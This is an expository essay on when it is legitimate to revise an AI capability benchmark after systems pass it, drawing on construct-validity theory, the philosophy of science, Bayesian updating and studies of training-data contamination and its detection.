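# When is it principled to revise an AI capability test after it has been passed?

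## What it means to pass a test and then revise it

In February 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, stopped reporting its models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability that it had curated in 2024. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months. OpenAI explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it stopped because the grading rejected some correct answers and models had seen some of the problems and solutions during training. It recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation after an audit described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

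A post-hoc revision is any change to a test's items, conditions, pass mark or meaning that people make once they know the results. Such revisions are common in artificial intelligence, and people often distrust them. The people revising a test may have found a real fault in it, or they may be moving the goalposts, which means changing what counts as success because a system has achieved it, with no independent reason. The two can look alike from outside, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how these tests work.

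### How a capability test works

A capability test, or benchmark, is a fixed set of tasks, called items, with a scoring rule, which people use to judge what an AI system can do. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, gives the example of finding the next number in the Fibonacci sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The correct answer, 21, gets an error of 0, and any other answer gets an error of 1. The test result is the average error over all items.

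Each item in SWE-bench starts from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source software projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the repair, and has to change the code to fix the problem. Grading programs then check that the problem is gone and that nothing else has broken. According to OpenAI, the model isn't shown these programs, and its change gets credit only if it passes all of them.

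A system trained on the exact test items could score well by recalling the answers, so developers try to keep those items out of the training data, and a few test makers keep the whole test set private.

A raw score also needs a point of comparison, usually a human result. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes a fair comparison as one in which people do the same tasks as the AI, with the same instructions, answer format and tools, and the sample represents adults with at least an upper secondary education. Much of the field does less. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), researchers often use whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, so "human level" can mean different things on different tests.

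A model's score can also depend heavily on the harness, the software that sets its tools, memory and number of attempts during a test. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro under a standard harness and 55.4% under Anthropic's own. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point range among six leading models under the standard harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that the direction of the effect varies by model, so evaluators cannot simply subtract it. The paper also cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a full one.

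### From a score to an ability

People care about the Fibonacci item mainly as evidence of the ability the test is meant to measure, which is called the construct. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of that ability. The idea comes from psychology. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) notes that testers in that field wanted to study things, such as personality, that they could not verify directly.

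Getting from "it scored 90%" to "it can reason" takes several steps. The score covers only the items on the test, so saying that the system can continue number sequences in general assumes that those items are a fair sample. Reasoning is broader still, because in the psychological theory that Freiesleben recommends as a starting point, it also includes logical syllogisms and planning, and has known relations to other abilities such as working memory. Listeners also understand "reasoning" as they would if someone said it of a person, and expect everything that usually comes with it. Researchers often skip these steps. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that they tend to report test results as if they were capabilities, and *Harder Than the Task* (2026) describes the same habit of treating a higher score as evidence that the model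 has got better at the whole class of tasks.

In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) names two conditions for a high score to indicate wider ability. The model must not have trained on the test, and it must have learned the concept the test was meant to measure. Many of the reasons people give for revising a passed test amount to claims that one of these conditions was not met.

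Contamination, the presence of test items, answers or close copies of them in a system's training data, breaks the condition about training. For example, when OpenAI gave its model GPT-5.2 a fragment of one problem description, the model wrote out the original programmer's repair. A near-duplicate is a training example that differs from a test item only in wording, numbers or small image changes. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) found near-duplicates for 3.3% of the test pictures in CIFAR-10 and 10% of those in CIFAR-100, two standard image collections. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) also looked for training examples that share a test item's logic but present it differently. One of their test items asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a differently written function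 that does this. It is less clear here than in the GPT-5.2 case whether learning from the training example invalidates the model's result or counts as legitimate preparation.

A shortcut breaks the condition about concepts because it is a cue that gives the right answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe image classifiers that seem to recognise cows but fail when the cow is not on grass. Animals use shortcuts too. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) describes Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic but was picking up unconscious cues from its owner.

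Saturation is a different problem, in which top scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates systems. This has happened with HumanEval, an older set of programming exercises. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to quantify saturation in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical uncertainty of that gap to get a ratio R. Their index, exp(−R²), approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its uncertainty. By this measure, 29 of 60 language tests showed high or very high saturation.

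That count depends heavily on how the formula treats test size. To stop very large tests from dominating, the default formula treats a test of n items as though it had only √n, so 500 items count as about 22. If the leader on such a test scores 81% and the fifth model 75%, the index is about 0.79, which falls in the "high" band. If the formula used all 500 items, the index would be about 0.005, which is "very low". The ranking of tests by saturation changes fairly little under this kind of adjustment, so it is safer to claim that one test is more saturated than another than to claim how many are saturated. If a saturated test was valid, the systems may have mastered the task, and Akhtar and colleagues see a need for revision only where the test has lost its resolution. They advise test makers to write the procedure for revising or retiring a test when they design the test.

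### Six kinds of revision

"They changed the test" can mean any of six things, and it helps to keep them apart.

- Correcting items: people repair or remove items that are faulty as they stand. To make SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, three engineers to a problem, and kept 500. Some of the faults had caused correct repairs to fail, so this revision could raise scores as well as clean them up.
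- Replacing items: new items take the place of old ones and are supposed to test the same ability. *Do We Train on Test Data?* swapped the near-duplicates in CIFAR for fresh pictures from the larger collection that CIFAR itself came from.
- Changing test conditions: the items stay, and the harness, instructions or tools change. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, notes in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* that it significantly upgraded its harness for the test in February 2026. Scores from before and after that date are hard to compare.
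- Raising the pass mark: the items and the score stay, and the bar goes up. A system that has beaten the average person now has to beat an expert.
- Changing the construct: people redefine the ability in question. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzles that are meant to be easy for humans and hard for machines. After some systems had beaten the first version with heavy computation, the second "sharpened the construct", in the words of *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). The organisers say openly that they will go on adapting the series. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) they write that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that ordinary people find easy and AI finds hard.
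- Withdrawing the conclusion: the test stays exactly as it was, and people stop drawing the old inference from it. OpenAI did this in February 2026. No item and no score changed, but the company no longer took a higher score as a sign of better programming.

A single decision can combine several of these revisions, and the announcement may mention only one. For example, introducing new puzzles that penalise heavy computation changes both the items and the construct. A test of a new construct cannot show that an earlier pass was false, because a system that passed the old test still has whatever ability that test measured. Withdrawing a conclusion is probably the easiest revision to make and the hardest for outsiders to check, since there is no new version of the test on which to rerun the old systems.

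### Two errors, and who pays for them

People can credit a system with an ability that it lacks, or deny it an ability that it has. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, illustrate this with two students. One cheats and passes without knowing the subject, and the other knows the subject but fails out of nerves. They define anthropomorphic bias as being too ready to see human abilities in a language model, and anthropocentric bias as holding models to human standards without good reason and so missing real competence. They complain that researchers who study language models look almost exclusively for models that pass without having the ability being tested. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that a single test result, whether a pass or a fail, does not establish whether a system has a capacity.

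Millière and Rathkopf describe a case in which the test conditions hid what language models could do. Lakretz and colleagues had found in 2022 that people beat the models at matching verbs to their subjects in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as the people or better. Lampinen changed the test after the results were known, and the change favoured the models, but a critic could have argued before seeing any scores that both sides should get the same help.

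Another dispute they describe is harder to judge. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models could match or surpass average human performance on letter puzzles of the form "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, saw the models' performance fall, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version also requires counting letter positions, which the models of the time did badly without a tool. Either side could accuse the other of moving the goalposts, since Lewis and Mitchell had changed the items after a pass and Webb and colleagues had discounted a failure after it happened. The counting defence can at least be tested, because if it is right, a model's score should recover when the model has a reliable way to count.

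The two errors harm different people. Crediting a program with an ability it lacks can harm patients, for example. Geirhos and colleagues describe a program that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to guess from how common pneumonia was there. A new hospital that trusted the original scores would have relied on a diagnostic skill the program barely had.

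Denying an ability that a model has harms the people who needed to be warned about it. Kearns points out that misjudging capabilities can obscure AI's effects on the labour market, which slows governments' response. Safety decisions can suffer too. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the ability to complete programming tasks unaided was a key component of one of the risk levels in the company's safety framework. A test that marks correct answers wrong can therefore make a model look less dangerous than it is.

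Sceptics are usually the ones accused of moving the goalposts, and the complaint has a long history. Nguyen notes that what counted as "intelligence" shifted over time as systems succeeded at tasks that had been hard. But enthusiasts can move the goalposts in the same ways. They can try different harnesses until the score rises, blame every failure on an incidental demand of the task, or promise a comparison with experts and then settle for one with average people. They also have their own bias. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), people who believed that AI can think tended to overestimate its reasoning and were more likely to criticise flaws in human arguments.

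We can learn little about whether a revision is principled from who made it or whether it raised or lowered the score. People who revise a test after it has been passed already know the result, and they usually have a view about what it should have been. We therefore need to know what else must be true of their revision before someone who doesn't share that view has good reason to accept it.

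## Theory: what would make a revision legitimate

Psychologists faced much the same problem long before AI researchers did. When a result on an anxiety test looks wrong, the fault may lie in the test or in the researchers' idea of what anxiety is. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) worked out how researchers could use evidence to decide which was at fault.

### What a score can support

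Cronbach and Meehl argue that a construct gets its meaning from a web of predictions, which they call a nomological network. In one of their examples, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test may measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If it measures anxiety, high scorers should strike their friends as tense and think less efficiently after painful electric shocks. If it measures ambition, scores should correlate with factors such as social class and career aims. The scores correlate with tension and the effect of shocks but hardly at all with class or career aims, so anxiety is the better interpretation.

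When a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or someone may have run the study badly. Cronbach and Meehl allow a researcher to draw any of these conclusions, but they require anyone who changes the test, its scoring or the theory to gather fresh data before publishing the new version, because otherwise it may just fit the result they already had. If the study was run badly, the researcher should run a proper one and report nothing in the meantime. By this standard, a critic who decides after a pass that the test never measured reasoning may well be right, but needs evidence beyond the pass that prompted the decision.

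Cronbach and Meehl also thought it naive to ask whether a test is valid, since a single test can support some inferences and not others. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, and the American Psychological Association's testing standards likewise hold that researchers validate a proposed interpretation or use of the scores rather than the test itself. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), discusses Kane's example of a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus. Kane listed seven assumptions behind that use of the score, and Messick pointed out that the list omitted one. A total score lets strength in some algebra skills make up for weakness in others, and nobody had checked whether that leads to good placements. An AI system's average score over a benchmark also lets strength in some skills make up for weakness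 in others.

So the objection that a test was flawed is incomplete until the critic says which inference the flaw undermines. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AI. Success on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, is much better evidence that a system can solve textbook linear algebra problems than that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. Salaudeen and colleagues complain that people often conclude that a test shows nothing because it fails to measure some broad ability, when it may support a narrower claim. A principled revision would therefore withdraw only the claims that the flaw affects.

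Messick sorts the possible faults into two kinds. A test can cover too little of the construct, as when a test of reasoning contains only arithmetic, or something irrelevant to the construct can affect the score. Irrelevant influences can make a test too hard, as when poor readers fail a history exam because of its difficult wording, or too easy, as when pupils already know the passage in a reading test. Contamination and shortcuts make a test too easy, while an awkward answer format or a poor harness makes it too hard. Messick admits that people will disagree about what is irrelevant. For example, skill in explaining mathematics seems irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power".

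Cronbach and Meehl describe a way to settle some of these disagreements, which they take from the psychologist Gulliksen. If coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their scores, the test remains a good measure of intellectual ability, but if it improves only their scores, the test is a poor one. For the nested-list item, whether training on a similar function spoiled the test depends on whether the model also got better at programming tasks outside the test.

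According to Messick, every test has both kinds of fault to some extent. AI tests have them too. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers defined the ability they tested, but nearly half of those definitions were of something contested. The percentages are somewhat uncertain because pairs of reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately. The sample also leaves out tests that companies release without peer review. But the reviewers found some weakness in almost every paper.

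This makes it very easy to find fault with a test after a system passes it. A critic who looks hard enough will nearly always find something, often a real fault, so finding one is by itself weak evidence about whether the pass was genuine. One of the review's own examples is GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The review judges that contamination has probably raised scores on it over time, but still calls it a generally valid measure of performance on such problems. It has more doubts about treating the scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

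### Ad hoc rescue and new predictions

Philosophers of science have asked a related question about theories. If someone holds that no machine can reason, and a machine then passes their test of reasoning, they can give up the theory or blame the test. Popper, in *Science* (1962), worried about a similar way of protecting theories. People can always save a theory from refutation by adding an assumption invented for the purpose, and Popper thought that this lowers or destroys the theory's scientific standing. He contrasted Einstein with the psychologist Alfred Adler. Einstein predicted that the sun would bend starlight by a certain amount, and observations of the 1919 eclipse could have refuted him. When Popper told Adler about a child who didn't seem to fit his theory, Adler explained the case at once without having seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience".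 Popper's remedy was for people to agree beforehand on what would count as a refutation.

Lakatos, in *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), thought that Popper's standard didn't fit the history of science. Scientists often keep a theory that the facts seem to contradict, and sometimes they are right to. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, calculated where the planet should be, and found Neptune. The philosopher Worrall notes that this rescue of the theory added content that astronomers could test independently. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, but no suitable body seemed to exist, and Einstein's theory eventually replaced Newton's (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Imre Lakatos*, 2016). Supposing an unseen body was sensible in both cases, and astronomers learned which supposition was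 right only because they could look for the body.

Lakatos therefore judged a series of theories over time. A research programme has a hard core that its supporters protect and a belt of further assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. The programme is progressive if the adjustments predict new facts and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if its supporters only make up explanations for facts they already know. Lakatos gave Marxism as an example because he thought Marxists had explained each failed prediction after the event.

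*Summits and Goalposts*, a 2026 essay, uses this distinction to separate principled revisions of AI tests from goalpost moving. When a system passes a test of "understanding" but still seems to lack something, the critic may have reached a false summit, from which the real one is now visible. The essay suggests judging critics by what they do next. A progressive critic explains what is missing, builds a test for it and makes new predictions. The essay gives the makers of the ARC-AGI puzzles as an example. A degenerating critic only adds reasons why the last pass didn't count.

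I think most people would agree that building a new test is better than making excuses, but the essay's standard is still too permissive. Suppose a critic is certain that no machine can reason. Every year she collects tasks that current systems fail, publishes them as a new test of reasoning, and predicts that the next round of systems will score below 10%. She is usually right. Her tests work and her predictions could have failed, so by the essay's standard she seems to be making progress. Yet no score could change her mind, because she takes a low score as confirmation and a high score as a reason to build another test. Her successful predictions are also weak support for her view, because she picked the tasks that machines fail. Someone who thinks that machines can reason but have uneven skills would have predicted the same low scores.

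The standard also excludes some revisions that are obviously fine. Correcting a wrong answer in the marking key predicts no new facts, but it shouldn't need a research programme to justify it. Lakatos said that a programme may take decades to become progressive, so the standard is little help to someone who has to judge a revision now.

The imaginary critic has made no commitment about her conclusion. It would be unreasonable to ask what would make her give up the whole view that machines cannot reason, since, as Lakatos pointed out, Newton's followers couldn't have said what would make them abandon his theory. But she can say in advance what a pass on this year's test would show, and agree to concede that much if a machine passes.

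### How much a pass should change our minds

Even a fair-minded critic has to decide how much a pass still counts for once a fault comes to light. Bayes' rule, which tells us how to update a probability on new evidence, gives a way of thinking about this. Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that a system has some ability. A system with the ability would pass the test 90% of the time, and a system without it would pass 10% of the time. The system passes. The probability that it has the ability is now

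(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 79%.

Then we learn that the answers had leaked, so a system without the ability would pass 60% of the time. The 0.10 in the formula becomes 0.60, and the result falls to 0.27 / 0.69, or about 39%. These numbers are invented, but the table shows how the conclusion depends on the rate of false passes when everything else stays the same.

| Chance that a system without the ability passes | Probability of the ability after a pass | Probability of the ability after a failure |
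|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 5% |
| 20% | 66% | 5% |
| 40% | 49% | 7% |
| 60% | 39% | 10% |
| 90% | 30% | 30% |

A leak matters here only to the extent that it raises the chance of a false pass. If a search finds copies of 40 of a test's 500 items in the training data, but the system does just as well on comparable items among the other 460, the leak probably made little difference and the answer stays close to 79%. So a critic has to show both that the leak happened and that it affected the result.

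This could be unfair to outside critics, who often can't measure the effect because they can't see the training data. But they can justify some discount without certainty. If we think the leak is equally likely to have raised the false-pass rate to 60% or left it unchanged, the average rate is 35% and the probability of the ability is about 52%. Better evidence about the leak would move that probability up or down.

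A tainted pass is still some evidence of the ability. In the example, it raises the probability from 30% to 39%, and it would be uninformative only if systems without the ability passed as often as systems with it. Suppose the system then passes a clean replacement test with the original 90% and 10% pass rates, and that the two results are independent once we know whether it has the ability. The probability rises to about 85%, compared with 79% if we had ignored the first pass.

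The same arithmetic applies to failures. If a pass would be no evidence that a system has the ability, then systems with and without the ability must pass equally often. They must then also fail equally often, so a failure would be no evidence that a system lacks the ability. Someone who would have given a pass no weight therefore can't cite a failure on the same test as evidence against the system.

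Passes and failures can still count unequally. Suppose 99% of systems with an ability pass a test, and so do 90% of systems without it. If we start out 30% confident that a system has the ability, a pass raises our confidence only to 32%, while a failure lowers it to 4%. A critic can reasonably give a pass on such an easy test much less weight than a failure, provided they said the test was easy before they saw the result.

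People can also disagree after a pass without anyone moving the goalposts. In the original example, someone who first put the chance that the system has the ability at 2% would go up to only about 16% after a clean pass, and could fairly still doubt that it does. Their reason would be their low starting point, so they would not need to find fault with the test.

### Six conditions

These arguments suggest six conditions for a revision that withdraws credit for an earlier pass or grants it for an earlier failure.

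1. Stated defect. The people revising the test name a specific fault, and it would still have been a fault if the result had gone the other way. Leaked answers meet this condition, because they spoil a test even for a system that fails to make use of them. "A machine managed to do it" does not.
2. Shown effect. They give evidence that the fault changed the result, or at least an estimate of how much it could have.
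3. Same construct. The revised test measures the same ability as the old one, or else they announce that they have changed the ability and say how.
4. Equal scrutiny. They check passes and failures equally hard, and hold humans and machines to the same standard.
5. Advance commitment. Before anyone runs the revised test, they say what will count as passing it and what they will concede if a system passes.
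6. Record kept. They rescore old systems on the revised test where they can, keep the old scores public, and acknowledge what the earlier result did show.

This list is a synthesis, and none of the works discussed above contains all of it. The same-construct condition is close to Cronbach and Meehl's view that it is especially important to distinguish a new interpretation of a term from its earlier meanings. Advance commitment combines Popper's demand for criteria laid down beforehand with Cronbach and Meehl's demand for fresh data, but the promise to concede something specific goes further than either. Lakatos thought honesty required keeping the record public, even for people who stay with a degenerating programme. *Measuring what Matters* recommends that anyone who adapts an existing benchmark explain the changes and compare results on the old and new versions. Rescoring old systems is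 a natural way to make that comparison.

The other three conditions rely more on inference. Messick's two kinds of fault cover what a defect can be, but the question of whether it would also have counted as a defect after the opposite result is an addition to his account. The condition of shown effect comes from the arithmetic of the leak. Equal scrutiny has some support in Messick, since irrelevant difficulty lowers scores and irrelevant easiness raises them, and a tester who looks for only one will get a biased picture. Its extension to comparisons between people and machines comes from cases like the nested-sentence test, where only the people had received training.

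Equal scrutiny of right and wrong answers matters even when every fault found is real. Suppose a test has 100 items and a pass mark of 80%, and a system gets exactly 80 right. A tenth of the items it got right are faulty, as are a tenth of those it got wrong. A sceptic checks only the right answers, removes 8 faulty items, and reports a score of 72 out of 92, or 78%, which is a fail. An enthusiast checks only the wrong answers, removes 2 faulty items, and reports 80 out of 98, or 82%. Someone who checked every item would remove all 10 faulty ones and report 72 out of 90, or 80%, the same as the original score.

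The burden of proof applies to any conclusion drawn from a test score, including the conclusion that a system lacks an ability because it scored badly. A sceptic might reply that the burden should fall on whoever says that the system has the ability, and Cronbach and Meehl do put the burden on the test when someone wants to use it in practice. A hospital, for example, may want stronger evidence before it trusts a diagnostic program than before it rejects one, because the two mistakes have different consequences. That justifies a higher bar for using the program, but it isn't evidence that the program can't diagnose.

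Many changes to tests don't need to meet all of these conditions. If a test is saturated and its makers publish harder items to separate the leading systems, they don't need to find a defect in the old test as long as they still count the old passes. They only need to meet the full list if they claim that the earlier systems never had the ability. Correcting a marking key also requires less, since the test usually has a pass mark and an agreed meaning already. The main requirement there is to rescore every system that took the test.

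### Learning from a near miss

Someone could object that the conditions are too strict, because we often don't know what we mean by a word until something almost fits it. When a system passes our test of reasoning but we can see that something is missing, we realise what we had been taking for granted. *Summits and Goalposts* compares such systems to the contrast dye that doctors use to make hidden structures show up on a scan. On this view, requiring the criteria to be fixed in advance would stop us from learning from these systems.

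The objection is right that concepts can improve in this way. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of temperature. People first judged heat by touch, and they took the thermometer seriously because it roughly agreed with touch. They came to trust it over touch because different observers got the same reading, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same point, and eventually the kinetic theory of heat explained why the mercury expanded. Cronbach and Meehl call this lifting ourselves by our bootstraps and consider it legitimate.

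But people came to trust the thermometer because it made many other observations more regular, not because it got rid of one unwelcome result. A refined concept of reasoning should likewise be useful beyond the system that prompted it. For example, it might help us predict which new tasks that system will fail, or explain differences between people that the old concept could not.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case from Lakatos's work on mathematics. Under Euler's formula, the number of corners of a polyhedron minus the number of edges plus the number of faces equals 2. For a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it, the result is 4. In Lakatos's dialogue, a pupil wants to scrap the conjecture, while the teacher thinks the proof still achieved something. Mathematicians can keep the formula by restricting it to a narrower class of solids, and they understand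 it better as a result. But they have to state the restriction in the theorem, and the hollow cube remains a counterexample to the original formula.

This is why the condition about constructs allows an announced change of definition. A critic who says "I used to think that this test captured reasoning, and I now think that reasoning also requires learning from experience" has learned something and is open about it. The earlier pass is still as much evidence of the narrower ability as it was before. If the critic instead says that reasoning always meant learning from experience, we can check that claim against what they wrote before the pass.

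We can also ask whether a sharpened concept would change how we describe people. The essay describes a student who had made close friends online, entirely through text. Thinking about AI companions made the student realise they had always assumed they would meet any of these friends who came to a nearby town. An AI companion can't meet the student, so perhaps it can't be a friend. But some human pen friends can never meet either, for instance because one is in prison for life. Someone who would still call them friends has found a real difference between human and AI companions, but hasn't shown that friendship requires being able to meet.

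## Searching for leaked answers and near-duplicates

When a model passes a test, critics often suspect that it saw the answers during training. Finding leaked answers in the training data would meet the condition of stating a defect, but showing that the leak affected the score requires different methods.

### How people look for leaks

Developers most often search the training data for strings of words that also appear in the test. For GPT-3, OpenAI counted 13 consecutive matching words as contamination, and for GPT-4 it counted 50 matching characters. The search is fast, but it raises false alarms when different questions share stock phrases. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two different algebra questions with the same answer options ("True, True", "False, False" and so on). A reading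 test based on Wikipedia will also match any training set that includes Wikipedia, whether or not the questions leaked. The search also misses paraphrases. When Yang and colleagues had a language model rephrase test questions, a search for ten matching words found none of them. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search tool that accepts inexact matches, and lists 36 test questions that only this looser search flagged.

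Embedding search compares meanings instead of words. It turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then flags training examples whose similarity to a test item is above a cut-off, which is hard to choose. Yang and colleagues found that a cut-off of 0.8 works for questions on abstract algebra but misses rephrased questions on sociology, while a cut-off of 0.4 produces many false alarms in algebra. They therefore used embeddings only to collect candidates, and asked a language model whether each pair was the same question.

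Both methods need the training data, which companies rarely publish. An outsider can instead show the model the first part of a test item and see whether it writes out the rest. This can produce false alarms because some endings are easy to guess. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave three models the first 80% of recent competition problems, and the models completed between 4% and 17% of them exactly. Given only the first 60%, the models completed none. The method also misses some leaks, since a model trained on a paraphrase may not reproduce the original wording.

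Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, use the order of the items. Test makers usually publish their items in an arbitrary order, and a model that never saw the file should find that order no more likely than any other. The method divides the test into blocks and computes for each block

s = log p(published order) − average log p(shuffled orders),

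where p is the probability that the model gives to the text. If the average of s over all blocks is reliably above zero, the model has probably trained on the file.

This method's rate of false alarms is known in advance, provided that the published order is arbitrary. Oren and colleagues suspected that the order wasn't arbitrary for at least 14 of the 57 parts of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. To see what the method misses, they trained a model on data in which they had planted ten tests. The method caught every test planted at least ten times and none of those planted once. It also can't detect paraphrases. They found little sign of leaks in five public models. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same method to multilingual tests and flagged every model except one. The multilingual tests may have leaked more, or their order may not have been arbitrary, and the method can't distinguish these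 explanations.

Dates can also help reveal a leak. If a model does worse on items written after its training data ends, it may have memorised the older ones. But the newer items may be harder, and a leak can stay hidden if they recycle old ones. Comparing older models with newer ones is even less reliable. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried this with 12 models, but for 9 of 11 tests, none was old enough to have avoided exposure. In a larger set of 69 models, the few unexposed ones were old and weak. The apparent effect of exposure on GSM8K, the school math test, was positive or negative depending on how they averaged the items.

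Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and gets rewards for good answers, makes leaks harder to detect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which models were trained on half of a test's questions, and ten detection methods were checked for whether they could tell the two halves apart. It reports that reinforcement learning concealed the contamination. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that methods that look for suspiciously probable text become unreliable when a model was trained on the test items during reinforcement learning. So if these methods find nothing in a recent reasoning model, that is only weak evidence that nothing leaked.

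### What the early searches found

In *Do We Train on Test Data?*, Barz and Denzler measured the effect of a leak in the CIFAR image collections, whose training sets contain near-duplicates of test pictures. They trained a small network to find the most similar training picture for each test picture. One person then inspected the pairs, starting with the closest, and stopped after 20 clearly different pairs in a row. The duplicates were much easier for the models. ResNet-110, a standard image classifier, got 2.9% of the duplicated test pictures in CIFAR-100 wrong, compared with 26.1% of the whole test.

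Replacing the duplicates with new images raised the average error by only 2.73 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 0.41 points on CIFAR-10. The ranking of the six classifiers stayed the same on CIFAR-100, and two of them swapped places on CIFAR-10. The duplicates had inflated every classifier's score but had little effect on their ranking.

If a leak helps only with the leaked items, it raises the score by roughly the share of items that leaked times the gain on those items. About 10% of CIFAR-100 leaked, and ResNet-110 got 97% of those pictures right, compared with about 71% of the others. That gives 0.10 × 26, or 2.6 points, a little less than the 3.2 points by which the classifier's error actually rose. Under the same assumption, a leak of 10% of the items can add at most 10 points, so a system that beat the pass mark by 15 points would have passed anyway. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) reports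 that removing near-duplicates from several image tests barely changed a large image model's results.

Leaks seemed to matter more in tests of factual knowledge. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) examined three tests whose makers had randomly split a pool of questions into a training set and a test set. The researchers checked 1,000 test questions from each by hand and found that 28% to 34% had a paraphrase in the training set, usually differing by a word or two. Between 58% and 72% of the test questions had an answer that also appeared in the training set. The researchers scored several systems separately on each kind of question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on one of the tests, Natural Questions.

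| System | All questions | Question has a paraphrase in training | Only the answer appears in training | Answer does not appear in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD, which looks things up in Wikipedia | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5-11B, which answers from memory | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, which answers from memory | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copying the answer to the most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

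BART did no better than a program that copies answers, and it almost never produced an answer it hadn't seen in training, so its total score was very poor evidence that it could answer new questions. The conclusion is less clear for FiD. Lewis and colleagues note that common answers, such as countries and public figures, appear less often among the questions in the last column, so those questions may have been harder for reasons unrelated to the leak. The same problem arises whenever someone deletes the leaked items from a test and reports the lower score on the rest.

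Yang and colleagues tested how far paraphrases could raise a score by training small models on rephrased versions of whole tests. A version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K, about as good as GPT-4 at the time. This is a worst case, since they trained on every item, with 16 passes for MMLU. They also found smaller leaks in real training data. Samples of widely used training collections contained paraphrases of 8% to 18% of HumanEval, the older set of programming exercises. A set of exercises written by an OpenAI model also contained paraphrases of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems, so developers can leak a test without copying it.

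### Truncated problems and copies in meaning

Researchers had found that Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, got better at standard mathematics tests even when its training rewarded answers at random, while Llama models did not. Wu and colleagues suspected that the training was helping Qwen recall memorised answers. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a popular test, and it reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems. The figure for Llama 3.1 was 3.8%. On a newer test, it was 0% for both models. Qwen also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, although many of them must have been impossible to solve as shown.

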